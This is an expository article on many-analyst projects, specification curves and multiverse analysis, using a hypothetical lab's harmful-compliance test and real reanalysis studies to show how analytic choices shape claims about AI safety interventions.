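# Many-analyst and robust-decision designs for testing claims about AI safety interventions

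## Claims about AI safety interventions and the choices behind them

People who build and test AI systems often claim that some change has made a system safer. The change may be a training method, a filter on the system's outputs, or a second system that monitors the first. The evidence is usually a number from a test, and that number depends on choices that another competent researcher could have made differently. Two kinds of method address this dependence. In a many-analysts project, independent teams answer the same question with the same data, and the organisers compare the results, which can differ a good deal. Robust decision making starts with the candidate actions. Analysts test each one against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them.

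An intervention claim is a claim that a change to an AI system, or to how people deploy it, alters a measured safety outcome by some amount. Testing it requires comparing the outcome with and without the change. For example, if a new model gave harmful answers to 20% of the test prompts, researchers can't attribute any effect to the change until they have run the same test without it.

Suppose a lab has a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. The lab invents a training method to stop the chatbot from helping with harmful requests, then tests the original and retrained models on the same 200 prompts. The original gives harmful help on 80 prompts (40%) and the retrained model on 40 (20%), so the lab announces that its method halves harmful compliance. The size of this hypothetical test is realistic, since Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025),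 in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the usual prompt set at 100 to 500.

### From test prompts to a verdict

The lab starts with test prompts. Some ask directly for something harmful, such as help with a phishing website. Others are jailbreaks, which disguise or pad the request to get past the model's training to refuse. The lab sends each prompt to both models and keeps all 400 outputs. A judge then has to label each output harmful or harmless before the results can be counted. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model following written instructions, and all of them make mistakes.

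A metric then reduces the labels to one number per model. Here it is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial test cases in which the judge labelled the system's output harmful. The name is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts the goals an attacker achieved, so a tester who tries each request fifty times and records a success if any try works will report a higher rate than one who tries it once. The invented lab took one answer per prompt.

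Next, a statistical model turns the two rates into an estimate of the effect and a measure of its uncertainty. In the simplest version, the lab subtracts 20 from 40 and calculates a margin of error. Then somebody gives a verdict, which usually goes beyond the calculated result. Chouldechova and colleagues separate descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. Here, the descriptive claim is that the judge labelled fewer of the retrained model's 200 outputs harmful, which is beyond dispute. The inferential claim is that the retrained model would also do better on other prompts of the same kind. The evaluative claim is that the model is safer, which holds only if this rate is a good indicator of safety. It may not be, because a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score of zero.

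### What the lab is trying to estimate

A statistician would ask the lab for its estimand, the exact quantity the study is meant to estimate, before discussing any method. *What Is Your Estimand?* urges authors to define it without reference to any statistical model. The lab's estimand might be the chance that the original model gives harmful help in a single answer, minus the chance that the retrained model does, across harmful requests like those in the test. The 20 points are an estimate of that difference.

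A comparison is invalid when its two sides have different estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues give a medical example. Comparing three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one would be invalid, and a larger trial would not fix the problem.

Even "on the test prompts" leaves a choice open. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a test's fixed questions from performance across the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty is larger for the wider population because the 200 prompts are only a sample from it.

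### Five choices behind the 20 points

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation protocol" to mean the full set of procedures in a test, including choosing items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its responses. The guide comes from an international network of public bodies and is written mainly for tests of capability. A real protocol contains dozens of decisions, but five are enough to show the difficulty.

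The lab used one language model as the judge, but it could just as well have used a different model, a smaller classifier trained for the job, or human raters. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check a model judge against human labels on a representative sample, and suggests they consider using several model judges. Another judge is a defensible alternative if it has passed such a check on outputs like these.

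**The threshold for "harmful".** In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tells the judge to count an answer as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, and as not harmful if it refuses, redirects or stays general. Suppose the lab did the same. Another lab might count any answer that goes along with the request, however useless, because the training is supposed to remove the willingness itself. Either standard is defensible, though they arguably belong to different estimands.

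**The prompt format.** Before a prompt reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a template, which includes markers that separate the user's words from the model's and often a system prompt of standing instructions. The lab used the template that the model's developer recommends. Beyer and colleagues compare a developer-recommended template with the default in a popular software library and with a version that has no system prompt. They regard all three as honest best efforts a researcher might make.

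**Unreadable verdicts.** A model judge sometimes fails to return its label in the fixed form that a script can parse. Zhang considers three ways to treat these cases: leave them out, count them as safe, or count them as harmful. Suppose the judge returned nothing readable for 16 of the retrained model's outputs and for none of the original's, and the lab counted the 16 as safe. Leaving them out would raise the retrained model's rate from 20% (40 of 200) to 22% (40 of 184), and counting them as harmful, as a cautious evaluator might, would raise it to 28% (56 of 200). With the same models and prompts, the effect is 20 points if the 16 are counted as safe, 18 if they are left out, and 12 if they are counted as harmful.

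**Regression or simple difference.** The lab subtracted one rate from the other. It could instead have fitted a regression, an equation that predicts each label from which model wrote the answer and other factors, such as the topic of the request. According to NIST, regressions that also estimate the difficulty of each question need more assumptions than a plain average, but often estimate the uncertainty more precisely. A regression for yes-or-no outcomes commonly gives its result in odds. With the same labels, the odds fall by 62.5%, from 80:120 to 40:160, while the rate falls by half.

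A specification is one complete combination of such choices. With three options for the unreadable verdicts and two for each of the other choices, the lab has 48 specifications, and it has reported one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, describe the decisions behind empirical results as "defensible, arbitrary and motivated". *Specification curve analysis* includes only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant. Applying these criteria also takes judgement, and Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when options are truly arbitrary and when one of them is better justified.

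### Sampling error and analytic variation

Sampling error arises because another 200 prompts from the same source would have given slightly different rates. The usual measure is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the value that an unlimited supply of prompts would give. Assuming the two sets of answers are unrelated, the lab's 20-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 29 points. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error.

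The lab can also get a more precise estimate without collecting more data, because both models answered the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing results question by question. If 44 prompts drew harmful help only from the original model and 4 only from the retrained one, the standard error drops to about 3.2 points.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Planners often aim for 80%, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates how many test items that requires. By the usual approximation, with independent sets of prompts and a 5% significance level, distinguishing a rate of 40% from a rate of 20% at that power takes about 80 prompts per model, while distinguishing 40% from 35% takes nearly 1,500.

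Analytic variation is the spread in results that comes from the choice of specification, and a bigger test does not reduce it. Suppose a second judge, as well checked as the first, labels the same 400 outputs and finds harmful help at rates of 35% and 25%, which makes the effect 10 points. If the lab ran 20,000 prompts and all the rates stayed the same, the first judge's interval would narrow to about 19 to 21 points and the second's to about 9 to 11. The estimated effect would still differ by 10 points depending on which judge the lab chose.

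A judge that is stricter on both models' outputs by the same amount distorts the comparison less. If it raises the rates from 40% and 20% to 50% and 30%, they still differ by 20 points, but the method no longer halves the rate. The difference changes when a choice affects one model's outputs more than the other's.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes the point algebraically by writing the variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) as a sum of terms. The term for differences among prompts is divided by the number of prompts, while the term for overall differences among judges is divided only by the number of judges. A further term, for a judge's quirks on particular prompts, is divided by both numbers, so a test with more prompts reduces some of the apparent disagreement between judges.

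Adding analysts runs into the opposite limit. For K analyses of one dataset, each with the same standard error se, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, give the standard error of the average effect as

√(se² + τ²/K)

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect across analysts, over and above sampling error. Take the lab's 4.5 points for se and suppose that τ is 5. With a single analysis the result is 6.7 points. Twenty-five teams bring it down to 4.6, and a thousand teams could not get it below 4.5, since they would all be working from the same 400 outputs. A single team with a hundred times as many prompts would be left with 5.0. Published margins of error normally cover only the sampling part. As Simonsohn and colleagues note, standard errors do not reflect the variability that analytic decisions bring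 in.

### A robust finding and a robust decision

Suppose the lab now runs all 48 specifications. Its researchers want to know whether the finding is robust, meaning that every defensible specification shows a reduction of at least some minimum size they have stated. But the manager who has to approve the release wants to know whether there is an action that would turn out acceptably whichever specification is right.

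A finding can hold under every analysis even though a decision based on it does not, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a company rule permits release if harmful compliance is at most 25%. The retrained model's rate is 20%, 22% or 28%, depending on which of the three treatments of unreadable verdicts is used. The training helped under all three, but the model fails the release rule if unreadable verdicts count as harmful. Now suppose the estimated reduction ranged from 2 to 22 points, but the training cost almost nothing and left the model's ordinary answers unchanged. The size of the effect would be uncertain, but using the method would still be the right choice under every specification.

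The statistician John Tukey made a related distinction between decisions and conclusions in a 1955 talk. As Lakens (2022) summarizes it in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, to decide is to "act for the present as if" something were so, which people can do while very unsure of the truth. A conclusion joins the body of accepted findings and stays there until unusually strong evidence overturns it, so researchers should reach conclusions only at low error rates and without weighing the consequences. Justin Esarey, in PolMeth's *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the two categories clear enough as description but could not separate them cleanly in method. For safety claims there is at least one practical difference. Someone checking a finding can work from the estimates and a minimum effect size, whereas someone checking a decision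 also needs a list of the available actions and some idea of how bad the consequences of each would be if the estimates were wrong.

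## What happens when many analysts study the same data

The lab's list of 48 specifications includes only the options its author thought of, and it doesn't show which options other researchers would have picked. The organisers of a many-analysts project find that out by giving other researchers the data to analyse.

The organisers fix a question and prepare a dataset. Teams sign up, choose their own methods and work without seeing one another's results. Each team sends back an estimate, usually with its code, and often adds a verdict in words on whether the data support the claim. The organisers convert the estimates to a common scale and examine the spread. In *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, Auspurg and Brüderl justify the design by reasoning that the more the results vary, the more uncertain the answer is and the less credible any single finding becomes.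 They also warn that these projects take a lot of resources.

Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, list many-analyst projects in neuroscience, economics, epidemiology, ecology, political science and psychology. In many of these projects the analysts' results diverged, and in a few they found statistically significant effects in opposite directions. They cite the Many-Analysts Religion Project, on religiosity and well-being, as an exception.

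### Twenty-nine teams and the red cards

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) tested whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain and the referees they had met in their careers, for a total of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters scored skin tone from photographs. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in total, finished the project.

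The organisers expressed the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, or 31% higher odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

The 20-to-9 split makes the disagreement look worse than it was. Two teams with practically the same estimate could fall on opposite sides of it. One of the nine estimated 1.18, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1.41, and one of the twenty estimated 1.25, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.49. The largest estimate, 2.93, had an interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which is compatible with almost any effect. Just over half of the teams' estimates were between 1.21 and 1.39.

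The teams still did not fully converge, even though each received comments on its plan from about five others before the final round. The nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials found a significant effect somewhat more often than the rest (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied just as much. Results also differed little by peer rating. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for plans that other analysts had rated highly before anyone saw the results, and 1.28 for lower-rated plans.

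A better explanation is that the teams were answering different questions (different estimands, in the terms of the previous section). The organisers' question can be read literally, as asking for a plain comparison of red-card rates between darker- and lighter-skinned players, or as a question about discrimination, which requires the analyst to hold constant whatever else might produce red cards, such as playing in defence. Three teams adjusted only for the number of games played, others adjusted for up to seven more variables, and the 29 teams used 21 different sets of variables. Fixing the question removes much of the spread. In 486 regressions on the same data, nearly all built to isolate discrimination, the odds ratios were all above 1 and had a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 across the 29 teams.

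This objection weakens the claim that competent people can't agree on what a dataset shows. It does less to defend the typical published study, because its author also has to turn a loosely worded question into a model and usually reports only one way of doing so.

### Seventy-three teams and immigration

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) tried to find the sources of the disagreement. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as pensions and health care. The teams received immigration figures and survey answers from 31 countries, with the surveys gathered in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. Teams could submit as many models as they liked, and 71 of them produced 1,253 models with numerical results.

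With each team weighted equally, a little over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero. A quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams also reached different conclusions. Some gave one for each of two measures of immigration, for a total of 89. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

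The organisers then read every model and coded 166 kinds of decision, and they could use 107 of these in their own statistics. Decisions about research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that much of the variation comes from choices too small or idiosyncratic to catalogue.

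That conclusion probably goes too far, because a large share of the variance can go unexplained even when every choice is recorded. The study also included a benchmark of 2,304 computer-generated models built from 23 known decisions. Those decisions determined every difference between the results, yet the same kind of analysis explained only about 16% of the variance. The rest presumably depended on how the decisions combined.

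Later figures from the same data imply that the middle 80% of estimates fell within a band about 0.12 wide, on a scale where 1 means that support changes by one standard deviation for each standard deviation change in immigration. Most teams therefore agreed that any effect was small, even when they disagreed about its sign. The paper drew criticism in the journal that had published it, and Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered one critic there in *Reply to Engzell*.

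The 12 verdicts of "untestable" would have been lost if the organisers had collected only numbers. Sarafoglou and colleagues object to collecting only numbers because it assumes that every team endorses the data and the design, and that one effect size can summarise each analysis. With 37 experts, they developed an 18-item questionnaire for teams to complete after their analysis. Teams use it to report how the results changed their belief in the effect and whether they consider the study's methods appropriate.

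### Whether analysts find what they expect

In the red-card project, Silberzahn and colleagues asked the team leaders four times how likely they thought the effect was. The leaders' answers at registration had a correlation of only 0.14 with their eventual estimates (95% interval −0.25 to 0.49), but the correlation was 0.43 by the time they submitted their final reports. That pattern fits analysts changing their minds after seeing results better than it fits them choosing methods to get the answer they wanted, though with only 29 teams, the study could have missed a moderately strong correlation at registration.

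The immigration project led to a sharper dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed its data. Before any analysis, each researcher had been asked whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The raw average estimates barely differed, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. After adjusting for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines, Borjas and Breznau found a gap of 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. Pro-immigration teams tended to find that immigration raises support for social programmes, while anti-immigration teams tended to find that it lowers support. Five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

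Four years earlier, Breznau had co-authored a paper that reached the opposite conclusion. The two analyses differ in what they hold constant. In 2022 the organisers included the researchers' views and their modelling choices in the same regression. If views affect results through the models people choose, that regression hides the effect, because it compares people with different views who chose similar models. Borjas and Breznau left the modelling choices out, which is the right approach for estimating the total influence of ideology.

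Borjas and Breznau's result may also depend on how they coded disciplines. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the numbers but found that this coding effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which went against the ideology hypothesis. With those teams included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's wider check of 84 models, in which the effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

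Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the charge of a coding error is false and that they see no reason to correct their conclusions. Whether or not the coding was an error, an effect that depends on how four teams' disciplines are coded is weak evidence. But the data include few anti-immigration teams, so they can't rule out a real effect either.

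These projects also removed much of the usual incentive to favor a particular result. Breznau and colleagues promised authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever the result. A company testing its own safety method has a stake in the answer, so the weak link between volunteers' beliefs and their results is little evidence of how such a company would choose its specification.

### Standard and nonstandard errors

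Two other large projects came from brain imaging and finance. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave the same brain scans to many research groups. Breznau and colleagues report that 65 teams took part and that their results varied widely. Menkveld and colleagues also found large variation among the 164 teams in their finance project. The organisers of both projects tried to explain the variation using factors such as peer ratings, the software used and whether others could reproduce a team's computations, with little success.

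In *Nonstandard errors* (2024), Menkveld and colleagues call this variation the nonstandard error. It is the spread in estimates across researchers who test the same hypothesis on the same data, whereas the ordinary standard error reflects variation from sampling. The nonstandard error corresponds to τ, the standard deviation across analysts, in the formula that Bartoš and colleagues use to average many analyses.

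By a rough comparison, the red-card estimates varied more between analysts than they would have between samples, even without the two largest estimates. A team with the median odds ratio of 1.31 had a standard error of about 0.09 on the log scale, which statisticians usually use for odds ratios. On the same scale, the standard deviation across the 29 teams was about 0.25, or 0.14 without the two largest estimates. Part of the 0.25 comes from teams interpreting the question differently, so it is best treated as the nonstandard error for the question as the organisers worded it.

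Recruiting more analysts gives a more precise measurement of the nonstandard error but does not bring their estimates closer together. The measured spread also depends on who volunteers. Analysts who all trained in the same department might agree closely because they share habits, and the small spread would then be falsely reassuring.

### One hundred published claims

Sceptics fairly objected that the organisers of all these projects may have picked questions on which they expected methods to clash, or datasets that allowed unusually many choices, so the results could represent the worst case. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) addressed this objection by taking 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 from a starting pool that was a stratified random sample from 62 journals. The project selected one claim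 from each study, and at least five people reanalysed each claim, for a total of 504 reanalyses by 457 analysts.

Every reanalyst received the original data and article. Their first task was to test the claim however they thought best and draw a single conclusion. Their second was to produce one statistical result that the organisers could compare with a particular result in the article, following a few instructions, such as which cases to exclude. Other volunteers judged whether the analyses were acceptable.

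To compare the results, Aczel and colleagues converted them where possible to Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. They had decided in advance to treat two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. By that standard, 34% of the 396 usable estimates matched the original. Widening the tolerance to 0.20 raised the share to 57%. All the reanalyses of a study fell within 0.05 of the original result in only 5% of the 95 studies, and within 0.20 in 23%.

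If the invented lab scores a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0, its drop in harmful answers from 40% to 20% is a d of about 0.45, close to the median of 0.43 in the original studies. The narrow band would then cover reductions from about 18 to 22 percentage points, and the wide band from about 11 to 29. Leaving out the unreadable verdicts cut the lab's effect to 18 points, which would just count as the same result under the narrow band. Counting them as harmful cut it to 12 points, which would count as the same result only under the wide band. The second judge's 10 points would fall outside both bands.

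The reanalyses reproduced the original conclusions more often than the original estimates. In 74% of them, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original authors. In 24% the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% an effect in the opposite direction. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 for the originals. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. Selection may also have contributed, because the organisers chose claims that rested on a statistically significant result, and reanalysis could weaken support for such claims more easily than strengthen it.

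### How much agreement makes a claim robust

How many of these published claims count as robust depends heavily on how much agreement among the reanalysts is required. In the same set of reanalyses, 34% of the claims counted as robust when all the reanalysts had to support the original claim, 39% when more than 80% of them had to, and 80% when more than half had to.

The jump is partly arithmetic. Most claims had five reanalyses, so a single dissenter lowers agreement to exactly 80%, which falls short of the middle standard of more than 80%. For those claims, the middle standard requires unanimity, whereas a majority standard is met even with two dissenters.

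If every reanalyst had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with the original on every claim, all five would have agreed with it on about 22% of the claims, and a majority on about 88%. The actual figures were 34% and 80%, which suggests that nearly all reanalysts agreed with the original on some claims and few did on others. Under the same assumption, ten reanalysts would have agreed unanimously on only about 5% of the claims. A project with more analysts will tend to find fewer unanimous results even if the underlying studies are no worse, so a report that every analyst agreed means little unless it also gives the number of analysts.

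### Experiments, expertise and what the reanalysts could change

Most tests of AI safety interventions are experiments, in which researchers decide which version of a system receives each prompt, rather than observational studies, in which they only record what happens. Aczel and colleagues found that 44% of the reanalysed estimates from experiments fell within 0.05 of the original, compared with 28% from observational studies. Analysts unanimously supported nearly half of the experimental claims and less than a third of the observational ones. Analysts probably have fewer choices to make with experimental data, because experimenters control how the data arise and there are usually fewer variables to adjust for. However, the comparison is exploratory, and the two groups of studies may differ in other ways.

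Even for experiments, more than half of the estimates fell outside the narrow band. The reanalysts also started from finished datasets, so they could exclude cases or change the statistical model, but they couldn't rerun the experiment with different materials or have someone else score the responses. In its test, the lab chooses the judge and prompt template before it has a table of results to share. If it gave outside analysts only its 400 labels, they might agree closely and still miss the largest source of variation. They would need at least the raw outputs to try another judge, and access to both models to try another template.

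Reanalysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, were no more likely to match the original results. Most rated themselves near the top, so the data provide little evidence about beginners. Among the peer-evaluated analyses, claims were more often robust when the analyses had medium ratings than when they had high ones. Aczel and colleagues leave open whether this difference is noise or a sign that sophisticated methods vary more. Larger samples did not produce more agreement either.

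Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the data, stops them from trying several analyses and reporting the most flattering one. But as Silberzahn and colleagues and Aczel and colleagues point out, researchers who preregister different defensible plans will still get different answers. If a lab preregisters its choice of judge, readers know that it did not pick the judge after seeing the results, but they still don't know what the results would have been with another judge.

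The true amount of disagreement could be higher or lower than these numbers. Five people can't cover every reasonable analysis of a dataset, and seeing the original article may have pulled the reanalysts towards its methods, though some may have wanted to find something new. The organisers also left out studies whose data they could not obtain and those whose results they had tried and failed to reproduce, which probably removed some of the more fragile work. The peer evaluators read descriptions of the methods and results but did not check that the analysis scripts matched them, so some of the differences may be mistakes rather than real disagreements about method.

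## Mistakes, different questions and defensible alternatives

When two teams report different effects from the same test, one of them may have made a mistake. They may also have estimated different quantities, or made different but reasonable choices while estimating the same one. The spread of results in a many-analysts project can combine all three kinds of disagreement, so it overstates the uncertainty about the answer until someone separates them.

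Suppose the lab's judge ends each verdict with "safe" or "unsafe", and a script counts an output as harmless whenever it finds "safe" in the verdict. Because "unsafe" contains "safe", the script counts every output as harmless. This is an error, and the lab would withdraw the resulting number as soon as someone pointed out the bug, since it isn't evidence of how well the training works.

By contrast, an attack success rate based on one try per request and a rate based on fifty can both be correct, because they have different estimands. Their average would not describe either an attacker who tries once or one who tries fifty times, so the lab should report both rates and label each with the question it answers.

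Defensible alternatives are different reasonable ways to answer the same question. The lab's two equally well-checked judges, which put the reduction at 20 and 10 points, are defensible alternatives if they use the same definition of "harmful". The reduction under that definition has a single true value, so at least one estimate is wrong, and nobody knows which. Of these kinds of disagreement, only this one should widen the range the lab reports, because it reflects real uncertainty about the answer.

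People can dispute which category a disagreement belongs to. Critics of the immigration study alleged a coding error, but Borjas and Breznau replied that the critics had presented no new evidence that justified correcting the conclusions. It helps to ask whether the analyst would make the same choice again after hearing the objection, and to get a ruling from someone who doesn't know which way the choice moves the result.

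### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. In *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented the exercise as a trial of testing methods. The tests measured ordinary capabilities rather than safety, but they produced the same kind of disagreements that safety tests do.

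One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step before answering. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The institutes then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to two settings. One was the limit on output length, which can cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. The other was parsing, in which a script picks the final answer out of the text. After the institutes aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

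With the correction, Singapore's failure rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so roughly six in ten of the failures it first counted came from the test set-up rather than the model's maths. Estimates of the uncertainty in the model's score should therefore exclude the original 89.9. That figure would be valid only as a measure of how the model performs with that length limit and that script.

The institutes found the problem because their scores disagreed. If all three had used the same faulty settings, the scores would have agreed and probably nobody would have looked. Similarly, a company that tests its own product and looks for bugs only after a disappointing result will correct the errors that hurt it and keep the ones that help. Checking the code and a sample of transcripts before anyone compares the scores would reduce that risk.

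After the correction, the UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US score. The two institutes gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match the standard errors expected with GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. If the two runs were independent, the gap would be about twice its standard error. The US and Singapore used the same eight worked examples, which implies that the UK used others. The gap could be due to the different examples or to chance. If the examples caused it, they are a good case of defensible alternatives, since there is no obvious reason to prefer either set.

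On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways and got different scores. In this test, a model answers questions about short passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, which reveals whether the model will make one up. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US used no examples, but it wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step and spent extra time tuning the prompt, and the model scored 82.7.

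Debugging would not make these scores agree. The UK's score is closer to how the model performs for someone who simply asks, while the US score is closer to how it can perform for someone who works hard on the prompt. An evaluator worried about a determined expert misusing a model would care more about the US score. The average of the three scores, 77.8, doesn't describe the model's performance for either kind of user. The question "How well does this model do on SQuAD 2.0?" is too vague to have one answer, though if that were the only question agreed on, one could still call the prompts defensible alternatives.

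The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported the distribution of scores across prompting strategies and noted that the right amount of prompt engineering depends on the purpose of the test. That is sensible as long as each score is labelled with the purpose of its test. The institutes also discussed preregistering future experiments, which would require them to decide the purpose before testing.

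### Running every defensible specification

Nobody can tell from the pilot which part of the US prompt helped. The institutes varied the examples, the step-by-step reasoning and the detail of the instructions. Even with two options for each, there are eight possible combinations, and the institutes ran three. A multiverse analysis would run all eight. In this method, the analyst runs all the defensible specifications, or a sample of them, and reports the whole spread of results.

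*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), a working-paper version of a later article, and *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) describe similar procedures. The analyst first fixes the question and the number to track, which for the lab is the reduction in harmful answers in percentage points. The analyst then lists the choices and the options for each. *Multicurious* suggests finding these through a systematic literature review, an expert panel or a many-analysts project in which each team contributes its preferred specification.

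The analyst then screens the options for theoretical justification, statistical validity and redundancy. Simonsohn and colleagues give the choice between log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) as an example of redundancy. Short and colleagues ask whether a specification would survive peer review if it were the only one in the paper.

Options that pass separately may not work together, so the analyst also has to check the combinations. The lab had 48 combinations. Suppose its alternative judge is a classifier that can apply either definition of "harmful" and always returns a readable label. The three treatments of unreadable verdicts then give identical results for the classifier, so 16 of the classifier's 24 specifications are duplicates, and dropping them leaves 32 in total. Since the two definitions of "harmful" arguably belong to different estimands, the lab should split the 32 into two multiverses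 of 16 and report them separately. It also has to convert any results in odds into percentage points before comparing them.

At this stage the lab can preregister the list, which makes it harder to drop specifications quietly later. Short and colleagues also advise recording every excluded combination with the reason. The lab then runs all the remaining specifications. If there are too many, a random sample of a few thousand is enough.

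A specification curve plots estimates from smallest to largest, with a column of marks under each one showing which options produced it. If the marks for one judge cluster at the low end while the marks for each prompt template are spread evenly, the choice of judge affects the estimates and the choice of template probably doesn't.

Simonsohn and colleagues tried this on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They built 1,728 specifications by varying five choices in the analysis. The estimates ran from one fewer death to 12 more and mostly had the predicted sign, but only 37 supported the claim with statistical significance. Critics had already published four letters objecting to particular choices in the original analysis, but the curve made it unnecessary to settle those objections. Even with the original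 selection of storms and treatment of storm damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant.

The analyst can also test the whole curve at once. Ordinary formulas don't apply because all the specifications use the same data, so Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the data instead. For each prompt, the lab would decide at random whether to swap the two models' answers, so that training has no effect in the shuffled data. It would then run all the specifications on many shuffled copies to see how often chance alone produces a curve as extreme as the real one. If that rarely happens, there is evidence of an effect somewhere in the multiverse, though the effect may be small and may not appear in every specification.

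### How poor specifications hide a sound effect

Peer reviewers might accept two methods even though one is clearly better. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore ask whether, before seeing any results, the analyst should expect the options to give the same answer. They treat options as equivalent, and so suitable for the same multiverse, if the options measure the same thing about equally well, target the same effect and have similar precision.

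When options are not equivalent, the analyst should normally use the best one. For example, if one judge agrees with human labels far more often than another, there is little reason to keep the weaker judge, although using it would not be a mistake like a bug. Options that target different effects need separate analyses. When nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or which is better, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend examining them separately in an openly exploratory analysis.

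Much of the disagreement over safety tests probably falls into this uncertain category. Truly equivalent options should differ only by noise. If two judges looked equivalent but gave reductions of 20 and 10 points, the lab has learned that they aren't interchangeable. It should look at the outputs on which they disagree rather than pick the judge with the larger effect. Short and colleagues warn that bias can enlarge an effect just as better measurement can.

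An example shows what happens without this screening. Suppose the lab has two good judges and two reasonable prompt templates, and the four specifications give reductions of 18, 19, 20 and 21 points, all well above zero. Someone then adds three crude keyword searches as further judges. Each labels only 60% of the harmful outputs and 60% of the harmless ones correctly. If the true rates of harmful output are 40% for the original model and 20% for the retrained one, each keyword search will on average flag 48% of the original model's outputs (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) and 44% of the retrained model's. The measured reduction shrinks to about 4 points, with a margin of error of about 10.

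There are now ten specifications, and six of them use a keyword search. The median reduction has dropped from 19.5 points to about 4, and the effect is typically significant in only four of the ten. A reader would conclude that the result is fragile, although the models and their outputs have not changed. A company could use the same trick to play down a harmful side effect.

The problem grows quickly with the number of choices. Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that if an analyst faces five choices and adds one inferior option to each, only one of the 32 resulting specifications is fully justified, or about 3% of the multiverse.

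They also demonstrated the problem on simulated data for 300 people, in which the true direct effect of inflammation on depression was 0.20 in standardised units. They mechanically combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and 27% of the effects were statistically significant, some of them in the wrong direction. When they kept only the options they could justify, six specifications remained. All six gave significant effects, between 0.14 and 0.16, which were below 0.20 because inflammation was measured imperfectly.

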